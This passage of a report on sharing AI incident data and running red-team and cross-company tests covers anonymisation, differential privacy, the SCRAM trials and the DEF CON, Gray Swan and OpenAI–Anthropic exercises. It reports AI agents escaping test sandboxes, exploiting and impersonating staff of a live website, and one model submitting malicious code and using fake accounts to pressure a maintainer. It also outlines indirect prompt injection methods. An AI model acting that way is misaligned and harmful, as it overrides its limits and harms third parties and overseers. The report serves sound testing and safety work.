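After masking, at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the transcripts. The models relied on ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job combined with a project and a time period. Adding false details protected speakers best on average, but it would make an incident report inaccurate, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Removing the risky passages worked almost as well, so it looks like the better choice for an incident scheme, unless those passages contain the lesson.

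The models could also harm people by guessing wrong. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific innocent person 82% of the time. An AI company could get the blame for a rival's accident in the same way.

Neither study tested incident reports or tried to identify companies. Leading AI developers are probably easier to identify than the people in these tests, because there are fewer of them and journalists write about them often. But an incident report doesn't need to include biographical details. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, so careful editing may still help.

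Writing style can also identify an author. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that attributes news articles to their authors partly by measuring style. They then used the agent's reasoning to guide a rewrite that made the authors harder to identify and kept the meaning. An editor should therefore rewrite a report in the scheme's own style, since a company's engineers may also write its public blog posts, which could be compared with the report.

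### When totals give a company away

Even if a scheme publishes only totals and no narratives, it can reveal a single company's figures. Suppose it reports that its five members had 40 incidents between them last year. If a sixth company then adds its figures for that year and the scheme publishes a corrected total of 52, anyone can work out that the newcomer had 12. The same subtraction works when a member leaves and the scheme recalculates the total without it.

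Differential privacy is a way to blur such totals by adding random noise. A method satisfies it if adding or removing one party's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the scheme chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a simple count, the usual formula, which *PriPeARL* (2018) gives in its account of LinkedIn's system, is:

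published count = true count + Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε

Laplace noise is a random number, usually close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. Its average size equals the scale. The sensitivity, Δ, is the most that one party's data can change the count.

With ε = 1, hiding a single incident takes little noise. One incident changes the count by one, so Δ is 1 and the noise averages 1 in either direction. A true total of 52 might come out as 51 or 54, so readers could still tell that the newcomer had roughly a dozen incidents. To hide a company's whole contribution, Δ has to be the largest number any one company could report. If the scheme caps that at 20, the noise averages 20, and the published total could easily be 30 or 75.

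The same noise would hardly matter with 600 companies and about 5,200 incidents, but with six companies it swamps the figures. Raising ε to 10 would cut the average noise to 2, but the permitted factor would then be about 22,000, which protects almost nobody. The privacy loss also adds up over repeated releases, as *Usable Differential Privacy* (2018) explains, so four quarterly totals with ε = 1 each add up to ε = 4 over a year. A small scheme would probably do better to publish totals rarely, in broad ranges, and without recalculating old ones when its membership changes.

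### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

Differential privacy protects the published total, but somebody usually still has to see each company's figures to calculate it. With additive secret sharing, companies can calculate a total without showing their figures to anyone.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, have had 12, 5 and 9 incidents. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so that 105 counts as 5. Each company splits its figure into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 99, and chooses the third so that all three add up to its figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other companies.

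| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 12 | 47 | 83 | 82 |
| B's figure, 5 | 31 | 60 | 14 |
| C's figure, 9 | 76 | 8 | 25 |
| Last two digits of the sum | 54 | 51 | 21 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and announces only the total at the bottom of its column. These totals add up to 126, which counts as 26, the correct sum of 12 + 5 + 9. A receives only the number 31 directly from B, and that number is equally likely whether B had five incidents or fifty.

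The method hides each organisation's figure during the calculation, but the total can still reveal information about those figures. Once A knows the total, it can subtract its own 12 and learn that B and C had 14 between them. If A and B share their figures, they can work out C's exactly. The method also gives no one a way to check whether B really had five incidents.

### MIT's SCRAM trials

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried a more elaborate version of this idea with real companies. *SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presents a platform for pooling data on losses from cyberattacks. Each company encrypts its figures, and a central server adds them up without decrypting them. Nobody can read the result until every company has helped to decrypt it with its own secret key. Companies therefore don't have to trust an intermediary, who might leak the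 data or have it stolen.

Seven large companies, with an average of 50,000 employees, supplied data on 50 incidents in the first trial, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. *Mind the Gap*, a later paper by team members Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, puts the number of companies at six. Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised ports (channels that should have been closed), and managing security logs badly. Every company had reported blocking such ports, so the pooled data gave security chiefs good reason to check a defence they all believed they had.

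The trial also reassured others. The team told Help Net Security that many companies had wanted to see the first results before contributing (*Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*). MIT went on to collect data from municipalities, with a sample of 84, as project researcher Weitzner (2024) shows in the lecture *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*.

Reynolds and colleagues then ran SCRAM with 25 large companies from one sector. The companies rated themselves on 22 security measures and reported every incident between January 2021 and June 2023 that cost more than $5,000. The average incident cost $145,000, and the average company could expect to lose $9,280 a year. Those two figures imply only about four incidents among the 25 companies in two and a half years.

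With so few incidents, the forecasts for individual companies are uncertain. The researchers estimated that a company with much weaker defences would lose $49,723 a year, over five times the average. But they could not inspect or clean the individual entries. The results also did not clearly show how many incidents fell into each cost range, so the researchers assumed a split they had seen in other sectors. The participants had expected larger losses, and some suspected that mainly well-defended companies had joined.

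Small numbers also weaken the privacy that SCRAM is meant to provide. *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, shows that the published totals can reveal sensitive information about individual participants. It does this with linear programming, a method that can find which values fit a set of constraints. Existing privacy methods proved inadequate for such small datasets, so the thesis proposes two others. One turns each figure into yes-or-no questions and randomises some of the answers, and the other groups similar values and publishes only a summary of each group.

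AI developers could use a system like SCRAM to calculate how many sandbox escapes occur per million test runs across the industry, which no single developer can work out alone. Like the banks' pooled losses, this rate would not explain what caused the incidents, so developers would also need a scheme that collects narratives.

### Anonymous or confidential reports

Removing identities can also remove information that other companies need. After the accidents in tests built by Irregular, for example, an editor might well have deleted the contractor's name, since it would have narrowed down which company had written the report. But the name was the most useful fact in the report, because with it the other three developers would have known to check their own tests. A fix may similarly depend on a software version or an unusual configuration that only one company uses.

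How much a scheme loses depends on whether it receives reports anonymously or in confidence.

| | Anonymous report | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | Sender must leave out anything that identifies it | Receiver gets everything and decides who needs it |
| Follow-up | Only if the sender returns to a secure mailbox | Receiver can call the sender |
| Duplicates | Two accounts of one event may look like two events | Receiver can match names and dates before removing them |
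| False reports | Receiver can judge only whether the story is plausible | Receiver can ask for logs |
| Risk to the sender | No name on file, but the text may give it away | A leak or a court demand for the records could expose it |

Confidential reporting is better on every row except the last. A confidential scheme could also publish the general lesson and privately tell the affected companies which software version or contractor was involved.

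Wei and Heim found that most compulsory schemes for organisations use either open or confidential reports. They suggest that anonymity is more useful to individuals who fear retaliation. An engineer who reports an escape that managers want to keep quiet has more to lose than the company, and may not trust anyone with their name.

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto's proposal for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, tries to protect identities while keeping the details others can learn from. It recommends a national hub where people could choose to reveal their identity to the staff alone. The hub's forms would require as little information as possible but leave room for much more. This would make reporting easier, but a company could fill in only the required fields and leave out everything useful, so the staff would still have to follow up for details.

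For AI developers, the best arrangement is probably to take company reports in confidence and keep a separate anonymous channel for employees. The staff could treat an anonymous message as a lead to check. For example, a message that agents are reaching the internet from a sandbox could prompt other developers to search their logs, even though it proves nothing by itself.

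## Running a red-team exercise open to outside testers

An organisation can learn how its AI systems fail, without waiting for an incident report, by inviting outsiders to attack them under agreed rules. Several developers did this at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. Since then Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run much larger competitions with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Outsiders try things that a developer's own staff have not thought of, but they are harder to control, so the organiser has to settle most questions before anyone starts.

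### Choosing the question, the targets and the testers

An exercise needs a specific question, such as "Can an email from a stranger make our assistant forward a customer's file?" From that, the organiser can work out which system to test, what counts as a success and what skills the testers need. "Is our assistant safe?" is a poor question because no result could answer it. The organiser should also know what it would do with each possible answer, since the exercise is a waste of money if the company would launch the assistant regardless.

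The target should normally be the system people will use, including its tools and safeguards. The results of OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face break-in varied greatly with the instructions and software around the model, so testers may learn little about the product by attacking the model alone.

An open contest suits questions where skill at attacking matters more than knowledge of a field. In Gray Swan's competitions, a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Prizes are a cheap way to find such people without knowing in advance who they are. The 2025 competition paid less than $3 per successful attack. Where knowledge of the field matters more, as when a hospital tests a chatbot that advises patients, the organiser would probably learn more from twenty nurses than from an open contest.

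### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the written terms on which testers may attack. They should cover at least:

- the systems, accounts and data that testers may attack, with everything else off limits
- forbidden methods, such as flooding a service with traffic or tricking the organiser's staff
- the start and end of the exercise
- what to do on reaching a real system or real personal data: stop, copy nothing and call a number that somebody answers
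- how long testers must keep their findings secret
- what the organiser promises in return, such as not suing anyone who kept to the rules

When the testers are AI agents, they need the same rules as human testers, but the organiser can't rely on instructions alone, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. Technical limits have to cover whatever the instructions leave out.

### Isolating the systems

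The easiest way to keep an attack from doing damage is to run the agent in a simulated environment. For its latest competitions, Gray Swan built its own booking and moderation websites. For other tools, it used prepared outputs or had a language model generate them. An agent that fell for an attack could therefore delete records or spend money without affecting anyone.

Tests of hacking skill are harder to simulate, because the agent needs real computers to attack. For one such test, the contractor Irregular invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that staff normally check invented names against existing companies and websites.

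Anthropic no longer blames the intrusions that followed from Irregular's tests mainly on the set-up. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that the company now also sees two problems in the model itself: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026) says Anthropic advises checking every path to the internet before a test, watching the logs live, reviewing transcripts more rigorously and vetting outside contractors more carefully.

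Government testers have had the same trouble. In July 2026, agents went beyond the limits of AISI's own cybersecurity tests in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and most of them part of one sustained effort. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm followed, and AISI (2026) has since improved its isolation and monitoring. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That seems the right standard, since many tests are meant to find out whether it does.

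### Scoring and appeals

A good scoring rule leaves little to argue about. In one scenario from the 2025 competition, an agent sold insulin, which had a legal price cap of $35 a vial. To succeed, a tester had to get the agent to sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more, which a program can check.

Other goals need judgement. In a later competition, testers had to make an agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with a pass mark of 7. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they based the pass mark on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, and a different mark would have given different success rates.

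Automated judges make mistakes, and testers with money at stake will complain, so the organiser needs a human to hear appeals. In 2025, experts from AISI and its American counterpart heard such appeals.

The judge should also rerun each winning attack. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed. A developer cannot tell from one accepted submission whether an attack works nearly every time or worked once by luck.

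Gray Swan also hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of aliases in random order. Otherwise testers might have concentrated on the most famous model, or on whichever appeared first in the menu.

### Who sees the results

The organiser should settle this before the first attack, because afterwards every developer will know how badly it did. Gray Swan's arrangement for the later competition is a useful model:

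| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Each participating developer | Attacks on its own models and on open-weight models |
| AISI and its American counterpart | Everything |
| The public | Success rates, the testing software without the attacks, and 95 attacks on one open-weight model that had worked on no closed model |

Limiting who receives the attacks keeps working ones away from criminals and stops rivals from seeing each other's weaknesses in detail. However, testers' attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked well on every other model. Under these rules, Anthropic and the two governments received those attacks, but the other developers had no right to them, even though they would probably have worked on their products too. Telling every affected developer about a flaw requires a separate arrangement.

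Developers need time to repair serious flaws before publication, but an open-ended delay lets them withhold the results for good. A fixed publication date, with a short extension for flaws they are still repairing, avoids both problems.

### DEF CON, 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON, held in Las Vegas in August 2023 with White House support, was the first large public exercise of this kind. It had 2,244 participants, according to the organisers' report, published in 2024. Each had up to 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt 21 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a false claim. One student got a chatbot to state that 9 + 10 = 21. The exercise used eight models, and participants did not know which one they were testing.

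The organisers accepted about 2,700 (15%) of the participants' 17,469 conversations as successful. The exercise showed that people with no special access could make leading chatbots break their rules in under an hour. It also gave the developers thousands of examples from a far more varied group than their own staff.

The exercise, held at a hacker convention, could not show much about how the models compared or how often they failed in everyday use. Participants were convention attendees who chose which challenges to attempt and were trying to score points. On average, each held only about eight conversations. The public results also came months later, and developers replace their models several times a year.

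### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan and AISI held a competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025 to test AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as a medical office and an online shop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and prizes totalled $171,800.

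More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at every kind of task testers set. The most effective method was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks addressed directly to the agent.

Many attacks transferred from one model to another. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. The organisers also tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. Most of these models, including two that had not been in the competition, broke their rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 tries.

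Gray Swan then ran a competition on indirect prompt injection alone, which it repeats with new scenarios and newer models. Dziemian and colleagues published full results for one three-week event in March 2026. The 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers successfully attacked Opus in 13 of the 37 main scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

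Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks on Opus that the researchers selected for a rerun succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Developers can therefore learn much more from attacks on models stronger than their own than from attacks on weaker ones.

Further rounds followed, the latest in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November. The newest exercise is a three-week public bounty that Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. It targets the agent software that companies use in their real products, so its results should be easier to apply than those from simulated shops. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date.

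### Why the number of attempts matters

Organisers calculate attack success rates in different ways. In the 2025 competition, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions, but only about 3.4% of individual attempts. In the later competition, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, as did 12.8% of the attacks that testers submitted for judging. Somebody who compared the first competition's 12.7% with the second's 3.2% would conclude that agents had become four times safer, but nearly all of that difference comes from counting sessions in one and attempts in the other.

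A low rate does not mean a weakness is hard to find. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, testers who make 1,000 tries have about a 63% chance of finding the weakness, because the chance that every try fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. They need about 3,000 tries to raise their chance to 95%. Even if 1,000 tries all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

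The next table applies the formula to the three exercises as if testers had spread their attempts evenly over every combination of model and task. They did not, so the last two rows are only a rough guide.

| | DEF CON 2023 | Gray Swan 2025 | Gray Swan, results of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 8 | 22 | 13 |
| Tasks | 21 | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 17,469 conversations | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
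| Successes | About 2,700 | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per model and task | About 100 | About 1,900 | About 500 |
| Chance of finding a one-in-1,000 weakness in a given model and task | About 10% | About 85% | About 40% |

The DEF CON exercise had the most participants but was the least likely to turn up a rare weakness, because each participant had so little time.

Real attempts are not independent, because testers learn from their failures and become more likely to succeed. But if a weakness appears only when an agent reads a calendar invitation, a million attacks by email will never reveal it. An organiser with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between trying more situations and trying each one more often.

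### From a competition to ordinary use

Suppose a company's agents read a million emails a day, one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and 0.5% of attacks succeed. An attack would then succeed about once every two days. A competition can help estimate only the success rate. It cannot show how many attackers there are in the real world, because the organiser recruited and paid the ones it studied.

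Even the success rate does not carry over directly. Testers in the indirect injection competition could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The real vulnerability may be higher, because the rates include beginners' failures, while a criminal would start with attacks that had already worked. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, 2.5% worked on Opus, five times its rate in the competition, and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL. Real attackers can also continue for more than one turn.

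Prizes also affect the figures. The 2025 competition rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. Participants who earn money for each success have good reason to reuse a trick that works. In the later competition, one participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks added 63 successes to the statistics but revealed only one flaw for a developer to repair.

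### The test that reached Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, to see how they would behave. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for benchmark answers that did not exist.

In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) summarises the accounts that both organisations published in November. The agents searched the site for hidden pages, tried to exploit its database and posed as Epoch employees, using their names and job titles. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site on its own computers. Twice, the agents worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one.

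Trajectory describes its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that there were three separate events and that the agents accessed no private data.

The copy failed because it gave the agents another place to work but did not stop them from leaving it. Much the same happened with Anthropic's practice visa form. Trajectory's instructions to "never give up" made this worse. A human tester given those instructions will usually still stop before entering someone else's system, but these agents did not.

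Epoch proposed three minimum standards for firms that test AI:

1. **Informed consent before a test.** The owner of any system that the agents might touch should agree to it first. This works only if the tester blocks every site whose owner has not agreed, since nobody can get consent from the whole internet.
2. **Active monitoring during the test.** Somebody should watch while the agents run and be able to stop them. Trajectory's experience suggests naming a deputy as well.
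3. **Full reporting afterwards.** The tester should tell those affected what the agents did, including attempts that failed.

No law required either organisation to publish. Neely argues that each was candid because it knew the other would publish too, though he concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. This pressure also depends on the victim noticing the incident, so a duty to report would matter most in cases like Anthropic's, where the victims had not noticed.

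### Publicity or repair

Critics say that public exercises do more for the sponsors' image than for the safety of their products. "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, found that exercises across the industry differed widely in what they tested, what they disclosed and how the findings were used. A developer can announce that thousands of hackers tested its model without saying what they found or whether it fixed the problems.

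The DEF CON organisers answered that, besides getting problems repaired, they had always wanted many more people to learn how to test these systems, because they thought the developers could not find all the problems alone. They also changed the format for the 2024 convention, where 495 participants attacked an open model called OLMo and a panel from the team responsible for the model's safety ruled on their reports. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024), a finding earned money if it showed that the model's public documentation needed to change, which is a modest repair but one that anyone can check.

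Gray Swan answers that developers receive the attacks on their own models and can use them to strengthen the next version. There is some sign of progress, as 16% of the attacks in the rerun succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google might have achieved that without the competition. Organisers could answer critics better by requiring each developer, as a condition of taking part, to publish which accepted findings it has fixed and which it has decided to leave.

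## Running tests between rival companies and between governments

Some of the people best placed to find a flaw in an AI model work for the developer's rivals or for a government, but developers rarely give them access. Banks and electricity companies have taken part in joint exercises for more than a decade, and AI developers could copy some of their methods.

### Covert attacks on banks

In 2014 the Bank of England started CBEST, a programme of simulated attacks on banks, insurers and the firms that run payment and trading systems. The European Central Bank (ECB) followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. The two work in much the same way:

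1. **Preparation.** The institution and its regulator choose the functions whose failure would do most damage, such as payments. A small control team inside the institution knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not.
2. **Threat intelligence.** A specialist firm works out who would plausibly attack this institution and how. It collects what a real attacker could learn about staff, suppliers and leaked passwords, and writes scenarios from it.
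3. **Covert attack.** Testers carry out the scenarios on the live systems, for at least twelve weeks under EU rules. The control team can stop them if something is about to break.
4. **Joint review.** The attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) go through the attack together to find what the defenders missed. ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) explains how to run this step, which became mandatory under TIBER-EU that year.
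5. **Repair plan.** The institution decides what to fix, who will do it and by when.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) acknowledges that a test attack on live systems can crash them or expose data. Regulators accept the risk because a test on a copy can't show whether the night shift would notice a real intruder. The test has no pass or fail grade, which makes it easier for a bank to be candid in the joint review.

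The regulator still learns how the bank's defences failed, and that kind of exposure kept American pilots silent in 1975. But large banks cannot decline, because an EU law called DORA requires significant institutions to undergo such a test at least every three years, as A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains. TIBER-EU is a handbook for meeting that requirement.

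### What thirteen tests found

Each year the Bank of England and its fellow regulators publish the common findings for the whole sector without naming any institution. Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Most of the weaknesses were basic:

- systems that nobody had patched or configured securely
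- weak passwords, and passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets or on shared drives
- helpdesks that did little to check who was calling
- networks with no barrier between development systems and the ones customers depend on
- monitoring too poorly tuned to catch an attack in its early stages

The institutions had also rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and on average their scores exceeded their targets in every area. Those scores seem inconsistent with the list above, which is a good reason to have somebody else do the testing.

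A reader can't tell which bank kept its passwords in a spreadsheet, because each finding is general enough to fit several banks. But the report leaves out how any single attack unfolded. That omission matters little to banks when the advice is to patch systems and protect passwords.

The authorities that run TIBER-EU tests also compare experience and revise the method through a Knowledge Centre hosted by the ECB. TIBER-EU allows joint tests of institutions that share important computer systems. AI developers that use the same contractor or cloud provider could run joint tests too.

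### GridEx

North American electricity companies practise responding to attacks together in GridEx, an exercise that the industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, runs every two years. Participants work from their own offices while the organisers send them news of a simulated cyber and physical attack as it unfolds, without attacking any live system. Executives and officials then discuss a severe scenario around a table.

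NERC, which oversees the grid's reliability and runs E-ISAC, reported that the 2023 exercise drew more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations (*GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*). More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, an increase that SecurityWeek (2025) attributes partly to new ways of participating. The 2025 scenario involved a sporting event, drones and military threats (RTO Insider, *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement*, 2026). NERC published its lessons in March 2026, less than four months after the exercise, in a report that also lists improvements planned for the next round in 2027 (American Public Power Association, 2026).

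The lessons are more about coordination than technology. After the 2023 exercise, executives were told to prepare ways to keep voice and data links open, and to improve coordination between industry and government in a large crisis. Practising how to find the owner of an unknown agent might have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect sooner after the July break-in.

### Whether these exercises reduced losses

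The Bank of England's reports count weaknesses rather than losses, and some of the weaknesses recur. The Bank's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) noted that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security, and the 2025 list is also mostly basic security. This doesn't prove that CBEST has failed, because the regulators test different institutions each year and the testers use whichever methods work. Retesting the same bank with the same scenarios after its repairs would be more informative.

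Comparing the losses of tested and untested banks would be harder, because regulators pick the most important banks for testing. Those banks also attract the most capable attackers and spend the most on security, so any difference in losses might have nothing to do with the tests.

The evidence that GridEx helps is mostly testimony. According to RTO Insider's *NERC*, officials from NERC and the federal government said the 2021 exercise had helped the industry prepare for current threats. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* reports that, after the 2023 exercise, E-ISAC's chief executive told reporters several participants had begun to act on the recommendations. These people run the exercise or take part in it. They may well be right, but North America has never suffered a coordinated attack on the scale that GridEx rehearses,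 so nobody can compare losses with and without the exercise.

In both schemes, competitors have taken part in common tests for years, and the organiser has published findings without embarrassing anyone. These are useful precedents, even without proof that the schemes reduced losses.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results on 27 August.

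Neither company gave the other its model weights or anything unreleased. OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through the public interface that paying customers use. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters that would have blocked the test questions, so the results describe the models more than the products built on them.

The table shows OpenAI's main findings. It ran the same tests on its own four models for comparison.

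| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 on the easier version |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Reasoning models mostly held out, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 less so |
| Answering factual questions | Questions about people and general knowledge, without web access | The Claude models refused as often as 70% of the time; OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong |
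| Scheming | 13 stressful scenarios, 100 runs each, counting forbidden actions and lies about them | Almost no difference between the two companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models and found that o3 behaved best, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. No model from either company appeared seriously misaligned.

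The exchange confirmed known flaws and exposed faults in the tests themselves, but it doesn't seem to have uncovered any unsuspected danger. OpenAI reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. It found the more unusual tests valuable, including one on whistleblowing, because they covered situations its own tests did not. In a statement quoted in heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, Anthropic said that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools.

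The results also became outdated quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before either report came out, and the new model was not part of the exchange.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude soon after the joint tests in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the dispute was unrelated to the tests. He also argued in the interview, according to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, that such collaboration matters more now that AI has reached a "consequential" stage.

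### Why a test built for one model misleads on another

OpenAI warned readers not to treat its results as a ranking because of how it had built the tests. For one test, human testers had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models disobey their instructions. OpenAI then replayed those exact conversations to Claude. Claude did very well, as OpenAI had expected, because the testers had been looking for weak points in OpenAI's models.

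For example, suppose models A and B are equally robust. Each is vulnerable to 10% of all attacks, and an attack that works on A is no more likely than any other to work on B. A's developer tries 1,000 attacks and keeps the 100 that succeed against A. When both models are tested on those 100, A fails every time and B fails about 10% of the time, so B looks ten times safer.

Now the developer trains A to resist those 100 attacks and runs the test again. A's failure rate falls to near zero, while B still fails about 10% of the time. A now looks much safer than B, but it may have improved only against those particular attacks.

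Real attacks often transfer between models, as Gray Swan's competitions showed, so the distortion is usually smaller. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, yet it found hardly any difference between the companies' models. That result alone doesn't show whether the models were alike or whether the choice of scenarios hid a difference.

Differences in how the models work also complicate joint tests. OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message", which ranks between the system's instructions and the user's. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left it out. In one test, the model played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. With a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, both higher than without one. Leaving out the message made the comparison fairer to both companies, but the results showed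 less about how OpenAI's models behave when a business uses that feature.

The automated grader was also a problem, because it recognised blunt refusals but often marked subtler ones as failures. In one case, a landlord asked how to reject disabled tenants without admitting it. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully and failed, although it hadn't helped the landlord discriminate. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. After reading many of the supposed failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.

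Two rival companies could avoid much of the bias that comes from who wrote the tests by each contributing the same number and reporting results for the two halves separately. If one company's model does better on both halves, who wrote the tests is unlikely to explain the result. The companies should also read a sample of transcripts together before publishing, since each will recognise how its own model refuses.

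### Attempts at a wider exchange in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second exchange. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the talks in September 2026. A summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*) gives the terms the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier in the year. A legally binding agreement would have given each company access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data.

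Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article on an investment site, goes further and reports that the deal fell through at the contract stage. Ehsan attributes this to a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That seems too strong, since the same two companies had managed a voluntary exchange the year before. Still, the proposed terms show how cautious they had become. A tester that keeps no data can't rerun an old conversation if the rival disputes the result, so the contract would have needed a neutral party to hold the records.

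Developers can also test a rival's released models without an exchange. In summer 2026 Anthropic (2026) ran simulations to see when agents would act against the people they worked for. It tested models from six developers, including itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Testing this way avoids months of negotiation and includes companies that would never sign an agreement. But Anthropic chose the scenarios and wrote up the results, and its rivals had no obligation to relax a safeguard or explain a strange answer.

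Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create their own standards body, without government oversight, to test advanced models before release. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. That authority is also an industry body, but a government agency approves its rules and can overturn its decisions, a check the three companies' body would lack.

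### Joint tests by government institutes

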